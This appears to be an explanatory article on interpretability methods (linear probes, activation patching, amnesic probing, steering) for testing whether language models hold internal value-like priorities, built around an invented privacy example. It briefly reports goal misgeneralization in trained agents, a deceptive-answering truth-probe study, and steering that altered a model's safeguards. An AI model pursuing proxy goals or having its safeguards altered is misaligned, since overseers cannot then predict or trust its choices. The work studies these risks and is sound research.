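# Testing whether a model's value-like priorities are causally present: probing, activation patching and causal tracing

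## What it means for a model to have a priority inside it

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show consistent patterns in their choices. They refuse certain requests, favour certain tasks, and protect certain interests when interests conflict. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside such a network between input and output. Some of its methods can test whether something inside the model corresponds to one of these patterns and produces the choices.

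Whether a model has a priority inside it matters mostly for prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, but training produces the inner workings, which developers in almost all cases do not understand. The paper defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Even a long list of a model's past choices may not provide that knowledge.

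### From tokens to a choice

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the software uses them to pick the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

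Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in terms of a residual stream, the running vector at each token position. A layer does not replace this vector. It reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at position $i$ after $L$ layers is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

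Here $x_i^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention part of layer $l$ adds, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Each attention head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at $i$. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and how it writes the result. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

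An activation is any intermediate number that the network computes at a given layer and position. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for somebody's address. The words that identify the person come early in the text, but the first word of the reply, perhaps "Sure" or "Sorry", depends on the logits at the last position. Information about the earlier words can affect that first word only if attention moves it to the last position, where it becomes part of the activations. So if a priority shapes the reply, some of those activations carry it. This narrows the search only somewhat, because the residual stream in a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions and carries a lot of other information.

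### Two phases of training and a character

Training sets the matrices in two main phases. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by teaching the network to predict what comes next in books, code, web forums and other documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it. Their example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want.

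A persona is the character whose words a language model is producing, such as a politician giving a speech or a chatbot's helpful assistant. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and "the Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is and leave open whether there are sources of agency outside the persona.

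A model can also act like an assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers once turned base models into rudimentary assistants by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. A chatbot's discreet behavior might come from post-training, from the human writing it learned from earlier, or from the text that precedes the user's message.

### Priorities in behaviour and priorities inside

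A value-like priority is a regular tendency to favour one kind of option or outcome over another when they conflict. This definition concerns only behaviour, and there is good evidence that models have such tendencies. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Larger models chose more consistently, and for the largest, the probability of a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models merely parrot opinions or have value systems that shape their decisions, and they take this consistency as a sign of value systems. But consistency alone does not settle the question, because a network could choose consistently either by comparing the options or by reproducing the opinions of a consistent sort of writer.

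A priority is causally present when an internal state encodes it and the model's own computation uses that state in choosing. A state can encode a priority without being used. For example, the activations might encode that a request concerns an absent third party while the refusal depends entirely on the word "address". The state must also be used in the model's normal computation. A researcher who overwrites activations with values that no ordinary input would produce may well get a refusal, but this shows how the network can be forced to refuse, which may differ from how it refuses without intervention.

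### An invented example: Ruth's address

In an invented example, an office assistant built on a language model has access to a staff directory. A user says he wants to send flowers to a colleague, Ruth, and asks for her home address. The assistant declines and offers to have the flowers delivered to her desk. Over several hundred requests in which a user's wish conflicts with a third party's privacy, the assistant protects the third party about nine times in ten. By the definition above, it has a value-like priority.

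Developers aim for something like this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, has the assistant give out the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number. It also lists refusing to give the office number as a violation, so the assistant cannot decide correctly from the words "phone number" alone. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), leaves more to judgment. It lists individual privacy and the right to access information among values that may conflict, and asks the model to weigh them.

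At least three mechanisms would produce the assistant's record. It might react to surface words, so that "home address" or "salary" raises the logits of "Sorry" whatever the request is about. It might be following an instruction or playing a role, because the operator's prompt mentions confidentiality or casts the assistant as a discreet secretary. Or it might have an internal ranking, with one state representing the harm to Ruth from disclosure, another the benefit to the user, and a comparison in which the harm usually outweighs the benefit.

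On the requests in the record, all three give the same answers. They part ways elsewhere:

| New situation | Reaction to words | Obedience to a prompt | Internal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks which door the courier should knock on this Saturday to find Ruth | Discloses | Declines | Declines |
| The user asks for the address and phone number of the mayor's office | Declines | Answers | Answers |
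| The operator deletes the confidentiality instruction and the secretary role | Declines | Discloses | Declines |

The table shows each mechanism in isolation, but a real network could contain all three at once. A ranking might also place the operator's instructions above privacy. An assistant with that ranking would disclose private information when the operator told it to, so an observer could easily mistake it for one that only obeys. The last row therefore deletes the instruction instead of reversing it.

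All three mechanisms are also causes inside the model. A detector for the phrase "home address" is an internal state that the network uses. Finding a state that drives refusals is therefore not enough to show that the model has a priority for privacy. A priority in the stronger sense, a trained motivational structure, would be a mechanism that training created or reshaped and that ranks options and drives choice across contexts.

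### Why familiar inputs cannot decide between them

Simple game-playing agents provide well-documented cases of training producing a mechanism other than the intended one. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the best-known case, CoinRun, in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. Similarly, agents that learned to find cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze still went to that corner after the cheese was moved. Watching these agents only in their original levels would not have shown whether they were pursuing the object or its usual location.

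*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates distinguishing levels, where the true goal and a proxy such as reaching the corner call for different behaviour, from non-distinguishing levels, where both call for the same behaviour. A low score on a distinguishing level could mean only that the agent is incompetent. The study therefore also scored its agents on the proxy goal, which it had never used in training, and found that they were still skilled enough to pursue it.

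*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. Let $S$ be the set of situations available in training, $U$ the goal that training rewards, and $\tilde{U}$ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between the two if, for every situation in $S$, the same policies (rules for choosing what to do) are optimal under both. Suppose also that $\tilde{U}$ diverges substantially from $U$ somewhere outside $S$. Then a training method that might output any agent that is optimal on $S$ might output one that pursues $\tilde{U}$ elsewhere, because such an agent performs optimally throughout training and its training scores can't rule it out. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or what the engineer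 would say, and these differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. For the office assistant, $U$ could reward protecting people's privacy and $\tilde{U}$ could reward refusing whenever certain words appear.

The theorem proves that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Real training methods favour some of the agents that fit the data over others, and what a model learned earlier can affect which one results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a pro-American outlook. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie,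 and fitted both values equally well. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Testing the assistant on new inputs, as in the table, can eliminate particular rival explanations, but the results still need interpreting. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that serve several people at once, includes calendar entries such as one saying that Avi has an oncology appointment from ten to eleven, when colleagues need to know only that Avi is busy. A short reminder that the details are sensitive had little effect on how often agents leaked them. The violation rate was 16.5 with the reminder alone and 5.9 when the agents also received a version of the entry without the private detail. The same leaks could have occurred because the agents gave privacy little weight, or because they gave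 it weight but failed to separate the useful fact from the private one.

Changes in behaviour after further training are hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), optimising a model for helpfulness erodes the norms it had learned about permission and boundaries. If the office assistant began handing out addresses after such training, the training might have reversed a ranking of priorities or weakened a learned response to certain words.

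### What there is to test

The behavioural question "does the assistant protect privacy?" thus gives way to five questions about the network:

- Is the priority encoded, meaning that the activations carry information about how Ruth's privacy compares with the user's wish?
- Is the encoded state an evaluation? Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, contrast representing an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, with representing it as cold, which is descriptive.
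- Does the model use the state, so that the choice would change if the state did?
- Does training explain it, or was it already there in the base model?
- Whose priority is it: the Assistant's, that of any character the model might write for, or the underlying network's?

Researchers have three basic ways to work on activations. They can read them by fitting a probe, a formula that predicts from the activations what the model will choose. They can swap them (activation patching), for instance by copying an activation from a run about Ruth's desk number into a run about her home address and checking whether the reply changes. They can also push them by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs (steering). Gilg and colleagues used all three on the open model Gemma-3-27B in a setup where it had to pick one of two tasks. Steering the activations at the words that described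 the tasks changed which one it carried out.

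## What a probe can and cannot show

A probe for preferences needs a number to predict for each option, and models do not provide one. Researchers therefore fit utilities to a model's choices, then train the probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations.

### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, by answering only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and varied the order of the options, because a model without a clear preference often gives the same letter regardless of the order. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a probability of one half for each outcome.

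To get from probabilities to utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats an option's utility as slightly different on each occasion: a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The option with the higher draw wins. If the draws for A and B are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$, and A wins whenever the difference is above zero. So

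$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose that for the office assistant, A is keeping Ruth's address private and B is giving the user what he asked for. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.25, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, the fraction is about 1.41, and $\Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$. The assistant should protect Ruth about 92 times in 100. With variances of 1 instead, the same gap in means gives only about 76.

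Fitting searches for the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves all the predictions the same, so a utility of 3 is meaningful only relative to the other utilities. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection of pairs. They then kept adding pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

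Mazeika and colleagues call their results stated preferences, because the model only says which outcome it would like. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead measures choices between real tasks, as do Gilg and colleagues. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether stated preferences affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do good work produced the better text in 77% of comparisons. Even a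 perfect probe for these utilities would therefore show only what the models pick when asked to choose.

A single utility per option also cannot represent every pattern of choices. In the formula, A wins more than half the time exactly when $\mu_A$ is greater than $\mu_B$, so no means and variances can produce a cycle. Yet Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found a cycle in the open model GPT-OSS 20B. Faced with a runaway car that had to hit somebody, the model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and question set they tried, the choices were more inconsistent than equal random noise around one ranking would explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.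 If a model mixes rankings, its fitted utility is an average, and a probe trained on that average may not match any state the model uses in a particular choice.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a similar doubt about the finding that coherence grows with scale. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with the same alternatives. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often each time the outcome improves. Without reasoning first, GPT-5.4 did so in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54%. Reasoning raised these figures to 59% and 74%, but the smaller model stayed ahead. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results suggest that a utility fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to slightly different ones.

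### Fitting a linear probe

Given a utility for each option, a linear probe tries to predict it from the activations:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations at one layer and one token, $w$ contains a weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the activations. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far $x$ lies along it.

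Researchers usually find the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\mu_i - w \cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum measures the probe's errors over all the options, and the ridge penalty, $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, discourages large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 5,000 weights trained on only 4,000 tasks could generally fit any utilities perfectly, including random ones, and would then do badly on new tasks.

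The experimenter also has to choose a layer and a token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a token in the middle of a task description cannot carry information about the words after it. Gilg and colleagues therefore considered tokens at the end of the user's message and chose the marker that closes the turn. Trying many layers and tokens and then reporting the best test score would overstate how well the probe works, because with enough attempts some combination scores well by chance. They therefore chose the layer and token using separate data. They fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set $\alpha$, and kept a further 1,000 for the test. The utilities of the test tasks came from an independent round of choices.

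### Larger models, better probes

Mazeika and colleagues gave each model one outcome at a time and recorded the activations. They trained a linear probe on the model's choices to compute a mean and variance for each outcome's utility from these activations, then checked how well those values predicted pairwise preferences in a test set. Accuracy improved with model size and with depth in the network. In the largest models, it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted without activations, with a free mean and variance for each outcome. They conclude that utility representations exist within the models' hidden states.

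At the least, the result means that a large model's activations for an outcome contain enough information to predict how that outcome will fare in a comparison, even when there is no other outcome to compare it with. The trend with size is harder to interpret. Larger models made more consistent choices in this experiment, which gives the probe a less noisy target. They probably also represent the content of a sentence better, so a probe that relied entirely on content would improve with size too. The main comparison also uses each model's best layer by test accuracy, which slightly favours models with many layers.

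The experiment also doesn't show whether the models use the information the probe found, because Mazeika and colleagues never changed the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the choices changed. They altered one model's preferences by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so this increase doesn't show whether the model's choices depend on the probe's direction.

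### What else a probe can pick up

A good fit can mislead even as evidence that a state is present. Suppose the office assistant protected somebody only in requests about staff records and helped only in requests about room bookings. A probe could then predict each choice perfectly by detecting the topic of the request.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three different benchmarks, 250 of each. They trained probes on the activations of the open model Qwen3-14B to tell the types of reasoning apart. At layer 32 of 40, accuracy was 100%, but a probe trained to identify the benchmark a question came from was also 100% accurate. When they removed from the activations everything linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length,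 accuracy on reasoning type fell to 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely an artefact of format, but their test does not support so strong a claim. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so subtracting the differences between benchmarks also subtracted the differences between types of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent reasoning types. The experiment does establish that data like these cannot be used to distinguish a representation of reasoning type from an effect of format.

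The best remedy is to collect data in which the suspect property varies independently, such as requests about staff records that the assistant should answer. Where that is difficult, researchers can leave a whole topic out of training and test the probe on it. A probe that only learned which topics the model favors will do badly on the omitted topic. Leaving out a topic does not help when the suspect property appears in every topic, such as how harmful a request sounds.

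Another remedy is a text-only baseline. Gilg and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the output of a separate model that turns a text into a vector representing its content, and their original probes outperformed these. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a related baseline in which researchers probe a copy of the network with random weights. Probes on such copies do surprisingly well, because even a random network preserves much information about its input. A probe's score therefore means little without the score of a probe on an untrained network for comparison.

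A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed tag, so "dog" might always be number 17. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

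A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on parts of speech, but the neural network could have memorised much of its answer. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its random-tag score to 80.6% while barely lowering its part-of-speech score. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

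*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike language. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. This matters for preferences because a utility belongs to a whole task or outcome, and there may be no repeated item to memorise.

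Newer work adapts the control to the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. For utilities, the equivalent control would shuffle the numbers among tasks on the same topic. A probe trained on the shuffled numbers can still learn which topics have higher utilities, so the real probe's advantage over it comes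 from differences among tasks within a topic.

The choice of control matters because selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. But Sahoo and colleagues' probe would very likely pass an ordinary control without meeting that standard. If the labels were shuffled across all 750 questions, a linear probe should get about a third of new questions right, which would give the real probe a selectivity of about 67 points. That result would still not show whether the probe had learned to recognize a type of reasoning or a benchmark.

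Leakage between training and test data is easier to prevent, but pairwise choices make it easy to miss. If an experimenter splits the comparisons at random, the same outcome will appear in different pairs in both sets, and the probe can do well by memorizing it. Splitting by outcome prevents this unless the list contains near-copies. Ajayi and colleagues note that three categories in Mazeika and colleagues' list, including power-seeking and self-preservation, already consist of stronger and weaker versions of the same outcomes. All versions of an outcome should go in the same set.

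### Removing what the probe found

A model may not use the information a probe finds in it, even if the probe passes all these checks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some encoders only on past-tense examples, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one type of encoder, it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had been trained on both tenses.

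Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4% (chance is 50%). Something similar could easily happen with preferences. A language model is trained on many texts about what people like and dislike, so it may represent how appealing a typical person would find an option even if the Assistant's choices don't depend on that representation.

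Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went from reading information to removing it. If a model relies on a property, then deleting the property from its activations should damage its performance. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed its direction from every activation vector:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After this step $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every input, so that probe gives the same output every time. A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the step until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. (With many labels, each round removes several directions.) Then they ran the rest of the network on what was left.

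Removing any directions may hurt performance, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As another check, they supplied the removed property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

BERT is an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. In one test, with its final activations intact and the words visible in the input, it predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

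| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The last row matters most for preferences. A probe could detect the starts of phrases far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may use it only in earlier layers. Even a correct negative result therefore applies only to the place where researchers removed the information. Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, but they tested only six properties, so this is weak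 evidence either way.

To remove information about 45 part-of-speech labels, the method had to remove 585 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and had to remove 765. Accuracy fell to 14.6% after targeted removal and to 4.9% after random removal, so by the method's own standard there was no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, given by the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. Removing these 45 directions reduced accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much of the original collapse in accuracy must have come from removing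 other information as well.

A utility probe has one direction, so removing that direction is far less destructive. But doing so also removes whatever correlates with utility along it, perhaps including the office assistant's ability to recognise personal data.

### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's weights reveal which parts of the activations matter to the model. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". An existing probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

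To split the activations into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. These directions are called features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active with strength $f_i$, then

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

so the size of $w \cdot d_i$ measures how much weight the probe puts on the feature. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by that size. They also ranked them by how much a small change in $f_i$ would move the logit difference between "True" and "False". Among the top 100 features in each ranking, only 12 were the same. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% from the top 16 to the top 200.

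They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 12 to 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for 16 random features. The highest rate, 27%, came from removing 54 shared features. On statements not used in the rankings, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

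Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction did matter, and the paper's title somewhat overstates its result. But the probe's weights did not identify the features behind the model's answers. One reason is that $w \cdot d_i$ ignores how active a feature is, and a feature can line up well with the probe but hardly ever be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for activity, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers.

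They also found a problem that applies to any probe with a penalty on its weights. In a second truth probe, whose weights depend on the strength of the penalty, accuracy on the training data stayed at 98% or above whatever the penalty. But the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. The lists for no penalty and the strongest penalty shared only 7% of all the features that appeared in either. Many different directions predicted the answer about equally well, so accuracy was no reason to prefer one of them.

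These results concern truth at one layer of one model, and the percentages need not hold for preferences. The reason for the mismatch should still apply, though, because researchers fit $w$ to predict a label without testing how later layers use the activations. This is true whether the label is a truth value or a utility. Utilities may well be the harder case, because they correlate with topic, harmfulness, difficulty and much else, all of which a probe can use. Choosing between two tasks also requires the model to compare them, and a probe applied to one task at a time does not measure that comparison.

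## Whether a probe reads an evaluation or only a topic

A probe that predicts a model's preferences well may have found a descriptive representation or an evaluative one. A descriptive representation encodes what an option is about, such as its topic. An evaluative representation encodes how favourable the option is in the current context. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) makes a similar distinction for minds in general, between representing facts and representing those facts as better or worse.

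### Holding the task fixed

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on AI welfare, Butlin considers two conditions a state might have to meet to evaluate something. The input condition is that the state tracks how good the thing is. This may not be enough, because tracking goodness always involves tracking some descriptive property. The output condition is that the state motivates suitable actions, such as pursuing the thing or avoiding it. But not every cause of action qualifies, since somebody may turn left at a junction out of habit without regarding the junction as good or bad.

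The input condition suggests a test in which the context of a task $t$ changes from $c$ to $c'$ while the task's text stays the same, so that the task's utility goes from $\mu(t,c)$ to $\mu(t,c')$. Let $r(t,c)$ be the probe's readout for task $t$ in context $c$. If the probe detects only the topic, $r(t,c') - r(t,c)$ should be close to zero. If it detects an evaluation, the difference should have the same sign as $\mu(t,c') - \mu(t,c)$ and grow with it. For the office assistant, the request for Ruth's address could stay the same word for word while an earlier message from Ruth asks the assistant to give her address to anybody sending flowers, which would make disclosure the better option without changing the topic.

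Ruth's message changes the facts as well as the preference, so a probe might respond to the fact that she consented. Prompts alone can't fully rule this out, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. They can, however, change the context in several ways and then intervene on the activations to test the output condition.

### New tasks and new topics

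Gilg and colleagues took their tasks from five public collections: real user messages to ChatGPT (WildChat), everyday instructions (Alpaca), competition mathematics (MATH), harmful requests (BailBench) and requests that set one value against another (STRESS-TEST). The default Assistant's favourites included comic stories, and its least preferred tasks included questions about bribery and false health claims.

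On new tasks, the probe's readout had a linear correlation with the fitted utilities of 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When tested on a topic left out of its training, the probe still reached correlations of 0.834 and 0.872. Its lead over the text-encoder baseline was also wider on omitted topics, so it had not merely learned which topics the Assistant likes.

The result also depends somewhat on which tasks are in the pool. Gilg and colleagues removed each of the five collections in turn and refitted everything. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed (correlations of 0.93 or more), but the probe's direction changed more. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.96 without BailBench to 0.71 without Alpaca.

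### Changing what the model prefers

The simplest prompts are "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", paired with tasks about cheese. In a harder version, Gilg and colleagues put the subject into an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, so that a model told to hate cheese still had its usual liking for mathematics. For each task, they compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in the probe's readout. Over eight subjects, the two changes correlated at 0.86. In a further 48 conditions, the prompt itself gave the model opposing preferences about the subject and the type of task, for instance by making it love cheese and find mathematics tedious, and the correlation was 0.88.

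Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character is either fascinated by TED talks on AI or finds them painfully dull. If the probe tracks preference, its readout should differ most between the two versions on the task about TED talks. The target task showed the largest difference of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, compared with about 1 in 50 by chance. Since both versions mention the same subject, a probe that only detected overlap between the prompt and the task would have failed this test.

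The most drastic change was an "evil" persona who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites and subtracted the harmless readout from the harmful one. On Gemma, the gap was −4.52 for the default Assistant and +1.15 for the evil persona, so harmful requests scored higher than their rewrites under the evil persona. The text encoder's gap stayed negative.

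This reversal appeared in only one of four cases, with Gemma's activations at the end of a prefilled reply. In the other three cases (the end of the user's message in both models, and after the reply in Qwen), the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference probe did. A shrinking gap is more than a topic detector would produce, but it is much weaker evidence than a reversal.

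### Steering the choice

All of this bears on Butlin's input condition. To test the output condition, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks and changed the activations at the tokens that described them:

$$x_i' = x_i + c\, s_i\, \bar{n}\, \hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of an activation vector at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. The sign $s_i$ is +1 on the tokens of the first task, −1 on those of the second and 0 elsewhere. As $c$ went from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 over 150 pairs. Random directions had no effect. The researchers chose 0.06 after seeing the results, and they had chosen the layer using trials that included some of the same tasks, but neither fact could plausibly explain an effect this large.

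Steering only one of the tasks moved the choice about half as far. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of that effect came from making the steered task less attractive, and trying to make it more attractive did little. Steering along the vector also affected Gemma's safeguards.

In Qwen, the probe predicted the model's utilities at 0.946 at the layer in question, but steering there changed the choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at the same strength. None of the other five layers did better. Raising $c$ as far as 2, which adds a vector twice as long as the activation, produced changes between 0.05 and 0.17 with no clear trend. The pilot used ten pairs, so it could have missed small effects, but not one as large as Gemma's. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and Gilg and colleagues cite other work in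 which steering along one direction was weak in such models. Whatever the reason, the vector has passed only tests of the input condition on Qwen.

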